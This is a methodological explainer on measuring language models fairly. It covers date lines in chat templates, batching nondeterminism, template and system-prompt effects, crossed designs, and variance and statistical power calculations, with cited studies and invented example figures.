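The default chat templates of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS insert the current date above the user's system prompt, so the full prompt changes every day, and even a careful tester can miss this. A hosting provider can also add the date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 for the date through the provider OpenRouter, with an empty system prompt and no internet access. The model gave the current date, although Qwen3's own template doesn't include it.

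To find out whether the date line in the system prompt affects scores, the researchers ran nine open-weight models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-OSS 120B, with every date in 2024 and changed nothing else. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and translation from English (WMT). A language model checked all the questions and found none whose answer depended on the date.

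For each model, the researchers compared the best date of the year with the worst. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Average gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.30 | 1.38 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | 3.80 | 2.43 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.46 | 0.33 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K | 7.75 | 3.03 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval | 4.81 | 1.83 | 7.32 |

The average gap across the three multiple-choice sets was 2.52 points. Translation scores also changed by up to 2.84 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On MMLU, Qwen3-Next 80B led GPT-OSS 120B on June 26 but trailed it on June 27.

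The date mostly changed answers the model was already unsure about. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84 percent when that answer stayed the same all year, and 42 percent when it didn't. Longer outputs have more points where the model is unsure. The researchers read only one token for each multiple-choice answer, but in GSM8K an early change of wording can change the rest of the solution. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step on MMLU made it more sensitive to the date. Giving the models five worked examples hardly helped, with an average multiple-choice gap of 2.27 points.

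These gaps look large partly because they compare the dates with the highest and lowest scores in a year. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 2.11 points on MMLU, but the standard deviation of its score across dates was only 0.78 percent of its average of about 67, or roughly half a point. If the scores follow a bell curve, two dates picked at random would typically differ by about 0.6 points. Changing the date could still reverse a small lead on MMLU, but it would be very unlikely to reverse a five-point lead.

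Scores showed no consistent trend over the year, so there was no good date to choose. When the researchers compared pairs of models on the same questions, or one model on different datasets, a given date moved both scores in the same direction only 51 percent of the time. If the library fixes one date for A and B, the comparison is repeatable, but the date's effect doesn't cancel out, because the same date can raise A's score and lower B's.

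Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured how much other changes affected Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU. Varying the batch size, the number of requests processed together, gave a standard deviation of 0.61 percent of the average score. Varying the numerical precision gave 0.52 percent, and varying the type of graphics card gave 0.48 percent. All three are below the 0.78 percent for the date, but not by much, and the study tried only three precisions and three cards, compared with a whole year of dates. Six different wordings of the system prompt also gave 0.78 percent, which suggests that the date acts like any other small edit to the system prompt, even though it changes without anyone choosing to edit the prompt.

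The GSM8K figures need more caution. For its longer outputs, the study used each model's default temperature with a fixed random seed. Repeating a run with the same date gave identical text, so the researchers attribute all the variation to the date. But any change to the prompt also changes which tokens the random numbers select. A new seed on the same date might have moved the scores just as much, and the researchers didn't compare seeds. Most of the GSM8K gaps are whole multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the runs used about a tenth of the dataset's 1,319 questions. If so, the average gap is about ten questions.

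The researchers recommend removing only the date from the template where possible, and otherwise using a fixed date and reporting it. Removing the date didn't noticeably help or harm the models, whose multiple-choice scores without it all fell within their range for the year. The library may want to keep the date, since visitors will ask whether the building is open tomorrow. In that case, the staff should put the same date, in the same words, into the prompt for both models and make sure neither template adds a second one.

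### Why temperature 0 and a fixed seed don't remove the noise

Even at temperature 0, rounding can make the same input give different outputs. A computer that keeps four significant digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, because it rounds after each addition. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 1,001. Language models add up a great many numbers, and the order can depend on how many requests the graphics card is processing at once. *The Token Not Taken (2026)* credits He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab with this explanation. Each calculation can be repeatable for a given batch of requests, but users of a shared server don't control which batch their request is in.

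In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how batching affects Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran the same text through the model alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the most likely next token at 32,640 points. The token changed at 62 points in float16, a common 16-bit format, and at 320 in a separate test of bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format. It never changed at full 32-bit precision. Running the text alone twice produced no changes, so batching caused the differences. All 62 changes in float16 occurred where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores.

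Even rates this low can affect many outputs, because one changed token alters everything the model writes after it. If 0.3 percent of tokens flipped independently, about 45 percent of 200-token outputs would contain at least one flip. In the researchers' GSM8K test, before they retrained the model to reduce the problem, 53.8 percent of outputs differed between the two batch sizes.

Studies disagree about how much these differences affect the scores. *Stochastic CHAOS (2026)* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature 0 could vary by double-digit percentages between repeated runs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a variation of only 0.61 percent for batch size, but their figure comes from single-token answers.

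The library can avoid most of this. *Beyond Reproducibility (2026)* identifies batch size as the factor that makes outputs vary on a single graphics card. If the staff process one request at a time on the same software and hardware, they should get the same outputs whenever they repeat the run. This is slow, but 200 short answers from 8-billion-parameter models won't take long.

They will then have a repeatable result, which is useful for finding mistakes but still contains noise. At a normal temperature, a fixed seed repeats one series of random choices, and another equally valid seed might turn some passes into fails. Giving A and B the same seed doesn't make chance affect them equally, because each model turns the random numbers into different tokens. At temperature 0 there are no random choices, but a new date or an extra space in the prompt can still change the output when two tokens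 are almost equally likely. If A passes 71 requests and B passes 68 (invented figures again), the staff could rerun the identical setup a hundred times and get the same scores each time without learning any more about which model will do better on next year's questions.

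## What the same system prompt does to different models

The library can now give A and B the same system prompt from the staff's file, but each model's chat template puts different text around it. Some templates add extra sentences, and some move the prompt into the visitor's message.

### One prompt, four inputs

Suppose the short prompt reads "Answer in at most three sentences. Send legal or medical questions to a librarian," and a visitor asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit.

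According to Google's guide to the format, Gemma 3 supports only two roles, user and model, and has no system turn. Its chat template therefore puts the system prompt at the top of the user's turn, as if the user had written both the rules and the question.

Gemma 4 puts system instructions in a separate turn, as Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes. Unsloth explains that users also switch on reasoning there by adding a special marker at the start of the system prompt.

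The Qwen2.5 chat template has a system turn and inserts a default prompt there if the tester doesn't supply one. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* gives the default text: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Qwen3 dropped this default.

Qwen3.8 adds text for a different purpose, to set the reasoning effort. A comment on edwardyoon79's *Update chat_template.jinja*, a proposed correction to the template, says the setting seems to insert a line such as "Reasoning effort is set to xhigh" into the system prompt. Interfaze describes the same mechanism on a page for a modified version of the model, and adds that the "medium" level inserts nothing. Since the default is "xhigh", a tester who never changes the setting gives Qwen3.8 a longer system prompt than the one in the file.

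| Model | With the library's system prompt | With no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | One user turn: the rules, then the question | One user turn: the question |
| Gemma 4 | A system turn with the rules, then a user turn | A user turn, plus a system turn for the marker if reasoning is on |
| Qwen2.5 | A system turn with the rules, then a user turn | A system turn with the Qwen default, then a user turn |
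| Qwen3.8, default effort | A system turn with the rules and a line about effort, then a user turn | Probably a system turn with only the line about effort, then a user turn |

There is some evidence that the role label affects a model's behavior even when the words stay the same. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some runs they also repeated the claim, character for character, in a user message, a tool result or a system message. The model openly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was moved out of the model's own reasoning, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 settings.

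The difference between the user and system roles was smaller, and its direction varied. With Llama 3.3 70B, the rate on arithmetic rose by 60.0 points with the user message and 86.7 with the system message. On logic puzzles, it rose by 93.3 points with the user message and 76.7 with the system message. Each setting had only 30 problems, and the system version also wrapped the claim in memory tags. Because the experiment moved errors between roles rather than instructions, it can't show how much Gemma 3 loses or gains by receiving the library's rules in the user's turn. It does give the staff a reason to check which role the rules are placed in.

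### Print the text each model receives

The staff should print the final text each model receives before they score anything. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the function `apply_chat_template` returns it as readable text when `tokenize` is set to false and `add_generation_prompt` to true. This takes a second and doesn't run the model. With two models, two system prompts and a version without a system prompt, the staff have six short texts to compare.

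Researchers should check that the whole system prompt appears exactly once in the formatted prompt and note which turn it is in. They should then look for anything they didn't write, such as a default identity, a line about reasoning or today's date. The formatted prompt should end with the marker that opens the model's turn.

Some template problems cause visible errors. The bug report *fix(chat_template): accept reasoning_effort="high"* says that Qwen3.8's template rejects the effort level "high," which the coding tool Claude Code sends by default, so every request fails. Problems that produce no error are worse. Gemma 3 has no tool role, so in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, its tool-result version was effectively the same as the version without the repeated claim. A tester who looked only at the scores would have recorded that tool results have no effect on Gemma 3.

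The printout has to come from the program that will run the models. The forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* describes two ways to get Gemma 4 into Ollama, a program for running models locally. Ollama's own copy uses code written for Gemma 4, while a copy downloaded directly from Hugging Face appears to come with a short generic template. If the staff print the text in Transformers but run the model in Ollama, they may check a text that the model never receives.

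The staff will install the winner with its own template, so they don't need to make the texts identical. They should keep each model's normal format, remove accidental additions and record the rest. A researcher who wants the rules in the same position for every model could put them in the user's turn. That removes one difference, but it tests models that have a system turn in a way their developers didn't intend.

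### A study of 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth's November 2026 study of refusals provides the most detailed evidence on how system prompts change model behavior. Its eight families of prompts instructed the model to answer directly, refuse harmful requests, ask for clarification, rely on evidence, follow higher-priority instructions, treat quoted text as data, offer safe alternatives, or analyze a text without following its instructions.

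The system prompts had three levels of clarity. At the vaguest level, one refusal prompt was "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit one specified which requests to refuse, and the third level added instructions for unclear cases. Each level had three wordings, and there were 72 prompts in total. The researchers also ran every model without a system prompt. Each of the ten open-weight models answered 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe.

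A model that refuses more unsafe requests under a new prompt may have become better at recognizing them, or it may be refusing more requests of all kinds. To tell these apart, the researchers used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It starts from two rates: H, the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F, the share of safe requests that it refuses.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

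c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. *Discriminability*, d′, is higher when the model's refusals better separate unsafe from safe requests. The *response criterion*, c, is lower when the model refuses more readily.

The library can use the same formulas for its rule about legal and medical questions, with a referral to a librarian in place of a refusal. These figures for one model under two prompts are invented.

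| | Legal and medical questions referred | Other questions referred | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Second prompt | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The model distinguishes the two kinds of question equally well under both prompts. But if 20 of the 100 questions are legal or medical, it handles 82 correctly under the first prompt and 88 under the second. If 80 are legal or medical, it handles 88 correctly under the first and 82 under the second. So a prompt can raise the pass rate by six points just because it suits the mix of questions, and the staff should report the two referral rates separately.

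In the actual study, system prompts affected the response criterion (partial eta squared of .286) much more than discriminability (.080). The average criterion was .302 under refusal prompts and .553 under prompts to answer directly. At the study's average d′ of about 2.37, this corresponds to refusing about 81 percent of unsafe requests and 7 percent of safe ones under refusal prompts, compared with about 74 and 4 percent under prompts to answer directly.

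Clearer prompts had a similar effect. The criterion fell from .506 with vague prompts to .435 with explicit prompts and .363 with explicit prompts that included a fallback, while d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The largest reported difference in d′ between two prompt families was 0.21, between prompts to answer directly (2.46) and prompts to rely on evidence (2.25). Two of the small models differed by more, with a d′ of 2.11 for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and 1.79 for Llama 3.1 8B.

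To save money, the researchers scored the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests, far fewer than the open-weight models. The 28 requests that all 13 models shared included just eight unsafe ones, so a single refusal changes H by 12.5 points. Gemini's d′ of 4.08 was the highest in the study, but it comes from this small set and isn't comparable with the open-weight models' values. The main pattern, a larger effect on the criterion than on discriminability, doesn't depend on these three models. Without them, the partial eta squared was .360 for the criterion and .063 for discriminability, compared with .215 and .060 for all 13 models on the 28 shared requests.

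The study's statistical analysis doesn't allow a prompt to affect some models differently from others, which limits its use for comparing two models. It adds together one effect for the model, one for the prompt family and one for the level of clarity, and treats any difference in how models respond to a prompt as error. The figures of .286 and .080 therefore describe a shift that the models have in common. The researchers do mention that the direction of the differences in d′ varied between models. They also pooled the three wordings of each prompt before the analysis, so their results don't show how much the wording mattered.

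### Large effects and small ones

Other studies differ on how much a prompt can change a model's score. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on clinical multiple-choice questions, using 200 questions from each of three datasets and five prompt styles for each question. The table gives accuracy in percent on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and leaves out Meditron, a medical model not trained to follow instructions.

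| Prompt style | Phi-3 Mini | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.5 | 47.5 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| Formal | 44.5 | 44.5 | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| Simplified | 42.5 | 46.0 | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| Role-play | 26.5 | 47.0 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| Direct | 48.0 | 43.5 | 35.0 | 50.5 |

Phi-3 Mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 percent with the direct prompt to 26.5 percent with a role-play prompt, in which it had to answer as a physician taking an exam. Hariprasad concludes that role-play prompts consistently lower accuracy in all the models, but the published scores don't support this for Llama 3.2. It scored higher on MedQA with role-play than with the direct prompt, and its highest score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, came with role-play.

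Some of Phi-3 Mini's drop may be due to answer formatting rather than to pretending to be a physician. The role-play prompt was the only one of the five styles that didn't tell the model to reply with only the letter. Hariprasad also cut every answer off after 10 tokens, so a model that began with a full sentence could run out of tokens before it reached the letter and be marked wrong. Across the five styles, 105 of Phi-3 Mini's 1,000 MedQA answers contained no readable choice. The paper doesn't break these down by style, so the number from the role-play prompt is unknown.

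Changing the system prompt had less effect on programming tasks, at least in the first comparisons. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, wrote five system prompts of 21 to 117 tokens, each adding a rule to the text of the one before. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-OSS 20B on 230 Java and 230 Python problems. At temperature 0 and with no worked examples, they compared each longer prompt with the shortest one, for 32 comparisons across models and languages. Only four showed a significant difference, all in Java. The smallest model did worse with the longer prompt in three of these, and the largest did better in the other.

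The other 28 changes may not have been zero. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 3 to 4 points higher in Java under every longer prompt, but 230 problems are too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

When the researchers added the same three worked examples to every request, the Java results changed, and 13 of 16 comparisons were now significant. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 7.0 percent of the Java problems under the shortest system prompt and 29.6 percent under one that added rules about the function's signature and error handling. Python still showed no significant differences. Perhaps the Java examples led the models to imitate the wrong format and the extra rules corrected that, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

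The smallest effects come from a German benchmark for public administration. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, asked 15 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to summarize 850 EU legal documents under three prompts, ranging from a generic line to a detailed prompt that specified four sections. The median difference between a model's best and worst overall scores across the prompts was 0.034, about 14 percent of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

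The same calculation works on the other two studies' published scores at temperature 0. In the table, the MÖVE scores range from 0 to 1 and the others are in percentage points.

| Test | Median change across prompts | Best model minus worst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MÖVE summaries | 0.034 | 0.242 | 14% |
| Java, no examples | 4.8 | 10.2 | 47% |
| Python, no examples | 3.7 | 7.9 | 47% |
| MedQA, four models | 10.3 | 8.7 | 118% |
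| Java, three fixed examples | 15.4 | 11.7 | 132% |

Part of the difference comes from how the studies measured it. The gap between the highest and lowest score grows with the number of prompts, and MÖVE tried three while the others tried five. Chance also shifts a pass rate on 200 questions more than it shifts an average of graded scores on 850 documents.

The choice of models matters at least as much. When models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the gap between best and worst is large, so the prompt's effect looks smaller than it might between two models of the same size. Even in MÖVE, some models moved by up to seven places between prompts, mostly in the middle of the table, where the scores were close. Dalerci and colleagues report an average Kendall's tau of 0.683 between the rankings, where 1 means the same order. With 15 models there are 105 pairs, so on average about 17 change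 order from one prompt to another.

Depending on the scoring method, a small change in form can also cause a large change in score. Adding an introductory sentence to a summary barely changes its score, but in the clinical test, a model could lose the whole point for putting a sentence before the letter. Under the library's three-sentence rule, a correct answer also fails if it has a fourth sentence. Recording correctness and rule-following separately would show the staff which of the two a prompt has changed.

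The effect of a system prompt also depends on the kind of instruction it contains. Usama and Chang counted how many layers, the successive stages of a model's computation, changed noticeably in each of 17 models when they added a system prompt. In the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50 percent of the layers on average, formatting instructions changed 45 percent, and safety instructions changed 7 percent.

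Averaged over all 20 prompts, the share of affected layers was 18 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and 69 percent in OLMo 2 7B, although the models are about the same size. Models with more affected layers also varied their wording more between prompts. Neither number measures quality, and template differences may again explain some of the gap.

Applying any single percentage from these studies to A and B would be a mistake, because the studies all used different tasks and only two varied the system prompt itself. Hariprasad and the MÖVE team instead changed the instructions that came with the question or document.

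### When the prompt changes the winner

Suppose the library has run its two prompts on the same 100 requests, with these invented results.

| Passes out of 100 | Prompt 1 (short) | Prompt 2 (long) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 55 | 58.5 |
| Model B | 54 | 61 | 57.5 |
| A minus B | +8 | −6 | +1 |

Under the short prompt A leads by 8 points, and under the long one it trails by 6. The interaction is the change in that gap:

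(55 − 61) − (62 − 54) = −14

The interaction is 14 points in size, and the minus sign means that the change favors B. (How certain the staff can be of those 14 points is a question for the analysis.)

When the prompt is switched, A loses seven passes and B gains seven, but the averages hide this. Across both prompts, A leads by one point, and across both models, each prompt has a pass rate of 58 percent. An analysis that assumes a prompt affects every model equally, like Gupta and Tanwisuth's, would show no effect of the prompt here.

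Interactions of this size do occur between small models. On MedQA, Phi-3 Mini led Llama 3.2 by 4.5 points with the direct prompt and trailed it by 20.5 with the role-play prompt, an interaction of 25 points. In the Java test without examples, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder tied at 32.6 percent under the shortest system prompt, but the larger one led by 35.2 to 26.5 percent under the longest.

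With an interaction like the library's, the better model depends on the prompt. If head office insists on the long prompt, B is the better choice. If the staff are free to pick the prompt, they can choose among four combinations of model and prompt. The two best, A with the short prompt and B with the long one, score almost the same, at 62 and 61.

The staff should also read the requests that A passed with the short prompt but failed with the long one. If most of those failures are answers with a fourth sentence, the examples in the long prompt may be making A less likely to follow the three-sentence limit. If A's printed text shows the long prompt inside the visitor's message, they might try a different layout before rejecting A.

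### The crossed design

The library could calculate the interaction only because it used a *crossed design*, in which every model runs with every system prompt on every request. If the staff had run only A with the short prompt and B with the long one, they would have seen 62 against 61 and couldn't have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt.

One short prompt and one long prompt still aren't enough to support general conclusions about short and long prompts, because the two texts also differ in tone, word order and examples. The staff therefore write three wordings of each type, all with the same rules. Suppose A's lead over B comes out as follows (invented figures again).

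| Wording | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | +8 | −6 |
| Second | +1 | +2 |
| Third | +3 | −5 |
| Average | +4 | −3 |

The interaction between model and prompt type is now 7 points instead of 14. The gap between the models also varies by 7 points among the short prompts and by 8 among the long ones, at least as much as the average gap differs between the two types. The wording may therefore matter as much as the length. With only the first row, the staff could easily have reported that B handles long prompts better.

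They should average the results over all three wordings rather than keep only the best, because the evidence for picking one would be weak. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts for each of three small models on mathematics and general knowledge, and repeated the ranking on five random sets of questions. With 100 questions per set, in four of the six combinations of model and task, the prompt that won most often came first in only two of the five sets. Clearly bad prompts stayed near the bottom, but the order among the good ones kept changing.

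The design also needs a run with no system prompt, because comparing two prompts can't show whether either one improves or worsens a model's answers. Suppose A answers 64 requests correctly without a system prompt, 66 with the short prompt and 57 with the long one. Then the long prompt is making A's answers worse, and the staff should fix it before they attribute the errors to A. They should compare these runs on correctness alone, because a model that never received the three-sentence rule can't be expected to follow it.

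"No system prompt" has to mean the same thing for both models, which the staff can check in the printed text. Gupta and Tanwisuth omitted the system message from their baseline and used each model's own template. One of their models was Qwen2.5 72B, so its baseline probably still contained the sentence about being Qwen. They excluded the baseline from their main statistical tests. If one of the library's models has such a default, the staff can send an empty system message and check whether that removes it. If it doesn't, they keep the default and report it.

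Each model answers the 100 requests seven times, once with each of the three short and three long wordings of the system prompt and once without a system prompt, for a total of 1,400 outputs across the models.

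## How many requests, and how many outputs for each

The crossed design gives the library 1,400 outputs, 1,200 under the six wordings of the system prompt and 200 with no system prompt. But under any one wording, each model answers only 100 requests, once each. Whether 100 is enough depends on how much the result would change if the staff repeated the whole experiment.

The result could change for two reasons. *Request noise* arises because the staff could have collected 100 other, equally suitable questions. *Output noise* arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

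*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example of output noise. One setup of a coding agent averaged 0.054 higher than another across five tasks. A single task accounted for the whole lead, since its advantage of 0.300 added 0.06 to the average. When Jarmak ran both setups three times, the advantage on that task disappeared and the overall lead fell to 0.0035. Repeating the runs could not reduce request noise, so Jarmak limits the conclusion to those five tasks.

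### The variance of the average gap

On one request, the gap between A and B is A's score minus B's, which is 1, 0 or −1 if outputs pass or fail. If both models answered that request thousands of times, the average gap would settle at some value, say 0.3. This average gap differs from request to request, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is the *request variance*. The gap for a single pair of outputs also varies around the request's average gap, and that variance, averaged over requests, is the *output variance*.

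The two variances add up, because the choice of request and the randomness of the outputs are separate sources of chance. Averaging K outputs per request divides the output variance by K but leaves the request variance as it was. Averaging over N independent requests then divides the whole sum by N:

variance of the average gap = (request variance + output variance / K) / N

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true gap due to chance alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a slightly more general version in which K can differ between the models.

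Suppose the request variance is 0.08 and the output variance is 0.17. (The figures are invented. An output variance of 0.17 would arise if each model's result were certain on about two-thirds of the requests and a coin toss on the rest.)

| Requests | Outputs per request | Outputs per model | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 29 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
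| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 |

The top three rows all have 50 outputs per model, but their standard errors differ fourfold. Reporting 50 outputs per model therefore means little without the number of requests that produced them. Fifty answers to one question show quite precisely which model is better at that question, but almost nothing about which is better at other questions.

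The staff won't see this problem in the data. If they treated 50 answers to one question as 50 independent results, they would calculate a standard error of about 6 points instead of 29. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls this error by its statistical name, pseudoreplication. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured its effect on 99 programming problems that each model attempted five times. Pooling all 495 attempts made the margin of error about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems.

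### How large the two kinds of noise are

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models. The method, *all-pairs comparison*, takes every pair of models that answered the same benchmark, subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, and calculates the variance of these differences. Where a benchmark has several outputs per question, Wang splits the variance into request and output parts. For MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, each model had about 1,000 outputs per problem.

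With one output per question, the total paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so the library can estimate it before running anything. At a pass rate of 58 percent, this gives 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24, so the invented total of 0.25 is realistic. The standard error of the gap between two models is then about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests where the models are close to guessing, because the differences between them are noisier.

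Wang also found that output noise usually exceeds request noise in paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the outputs. The same questions tend to be hard for models with similar training, so subtracting their scores question by question removes that shared difficulty but leaves the randomness of each model's outputs.

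Wang's example uses models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The table shows how large a measured gap must be to count as significant at the usual 5 percent level.

| Method | Standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one output per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many outputs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one output per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
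| Paired, averaged over many outputs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging together reduce the gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4, with the same 164 problems.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness. The library's outputs must also follow the system prompt, so the balance of variance between requests and between outputs for the same request could be different.

### When to repeat and when to add requests

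If every output takes the same compute and new requests take no extra effort, new requests are a better use of the budget than repeats. With a fixed total of N × K outputs per model, the variance is (K × request variance + output variance) / total, which grows with K. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on language models as graders, also concludes that it is best to use one output per request until the requests run out, and only then add repeats. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, likewise puts extra budget for the MMLU benchmark into new questions first.

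New requests are rarely free, though. For each one, the library's staff have to choose a question and look up the right answer. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of outputs per request:

K = √[(output variance × cost of a new request) / (request variance × cost of one more output)]

Suppose that preparing a request takes ten minutes and grading one output from each model takes one minute in total. The formula then gives 4.6 outputs per model for each request. In 25 hours, the staff could grade one output per model for 136 requests, with a standard error of 4.3 points, or five outputs per model for 100 requests, with a standard error of 3.4 points. If preparing a request took only one minute, the formula would give about 1.5 outputs, and the staff should spend nearly all their time on new requests.

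Zhou and colleagues see much less value in repeats than Wang does. They ran 16 models on their programming problems and estimated that unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error on a score by 14 percent for the median model and by 23 percent at most. On about 80 percent of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times.

The two studies are compatible because these margins are for each model's own score, not for the gap between two models. A single model's margin includes all the variation in difficulty between problems. Sampling more outputs per problem can't reduce that variation, but comparing two models on the same problems largely removes it. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, at which outputs vary less than at higher temperatures. With the library's invented variances, five outputs per request would narrow the margin around the gap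 by 32 percent, and unlimited outputs would narrow it by 43 percent.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to avoid output noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature. Suppose a model's chance of getting each true-or-false question right is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. At temperature 1, the request variance of its score is 1/12 and the output variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the output variance falls to zero but the request variance triples to 1/4. The total is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature 0, sampling more outputs per request can't reduce it. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a code reasoning benchmark, where request noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and output noise was larger at 0.8, with about the same total.

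If the answer to a test question is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the tester can read the probability that an open-weight model gives to the right answer and use it as the score. Miller points out that this removes output noise completely without generating any repeats. The method doesn't work for the library's free-text answers or for models that reason before answering.

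The crossed design already repeats each request, because every model answers it under six wordings of the system prompt. The gap between models averaged over all six wordings therefore has much less output noise than the gap under one. If the wordings don't change which requests favor which model, the standard error of the average gap is about 3.3 points, compared with 5.0 for any single wording.

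### The smallest gap an experiment can detect

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. By the usual convention, a study detects a gap when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap falls below that threshold by chance about half the time, so the power is only about 50 percent. The gaps in the HumanEval table are of this size.

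Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. For that, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in total:

smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √(paired variance / N)

The paired variance here is the request variance plus the output variance divided by K, the number of outputs per request. With the library's figures, it is 0.25 when K is 1 and 0.114 when K is 5.

| Requests | One output each | Five outputs each |
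|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 9.5 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 6.7 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 3.0 points |

The staff need four times as many requests to halve the detectable gap. Gaps smaller than the detectable one can still be significant, but the staff will miss them more than one time in five.

Published tables can list smaller detectable gaps than the formula gives. *Music I Care About* (2026), a paper on music perception benchmarks, lists 8 points for 150 questions and 2 points for 1,500, where the formula gives about 11 and 3.6. But each of its tests used scores from ten random subsets of that size, so someone who runs a single set of 150 questions shouldn't expect to detect an 8-point gap reliably.

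Jarmak recommends planning for the smallest difference that would change the decision, not the difference the tester hopes to find. Suppose A is slower than B, and the library would accept the longer wait only if A's pass rate were at least 8 percentage points higher. With the short prompt, A passed 62 of the 100 requests and B passed 54. Suppose also that A alone passed 17 and B alone passed 9, so the two models' results differed on 26 percent of the requests.

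For scores that are only pass or fail, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, show that the paired variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the gap. Here that is 0.26 − 0.08², or 0.2536. The number of requests needed for 80 percent power is

N = 2.80² × 0.2536 / 0.08² ≈ 311

If each model answered a separate set of requests, the variances of the two scores would add up to 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.484. The library would then need about 594 requests for each model, or 1,188 in total. If both models answer the same requests, it needs only 311 requests and 622 outputs.

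The existing 100 requests are far too few for this purpose, because a comparison using them would detect a true 8-point gap only a little over a third of the time. With five outputs per request, about 140 requests would be enough, but each model would have to produce 700 outputs instead of 311.

The disagreement rate matters because requests that both models pass, or both fail, don't show which one is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared several changes to a system that answers questions about videos. Some changes altered the result on only 2.5 to 7.5 percent of the questions. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from one of these was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from a change that altered many more results.

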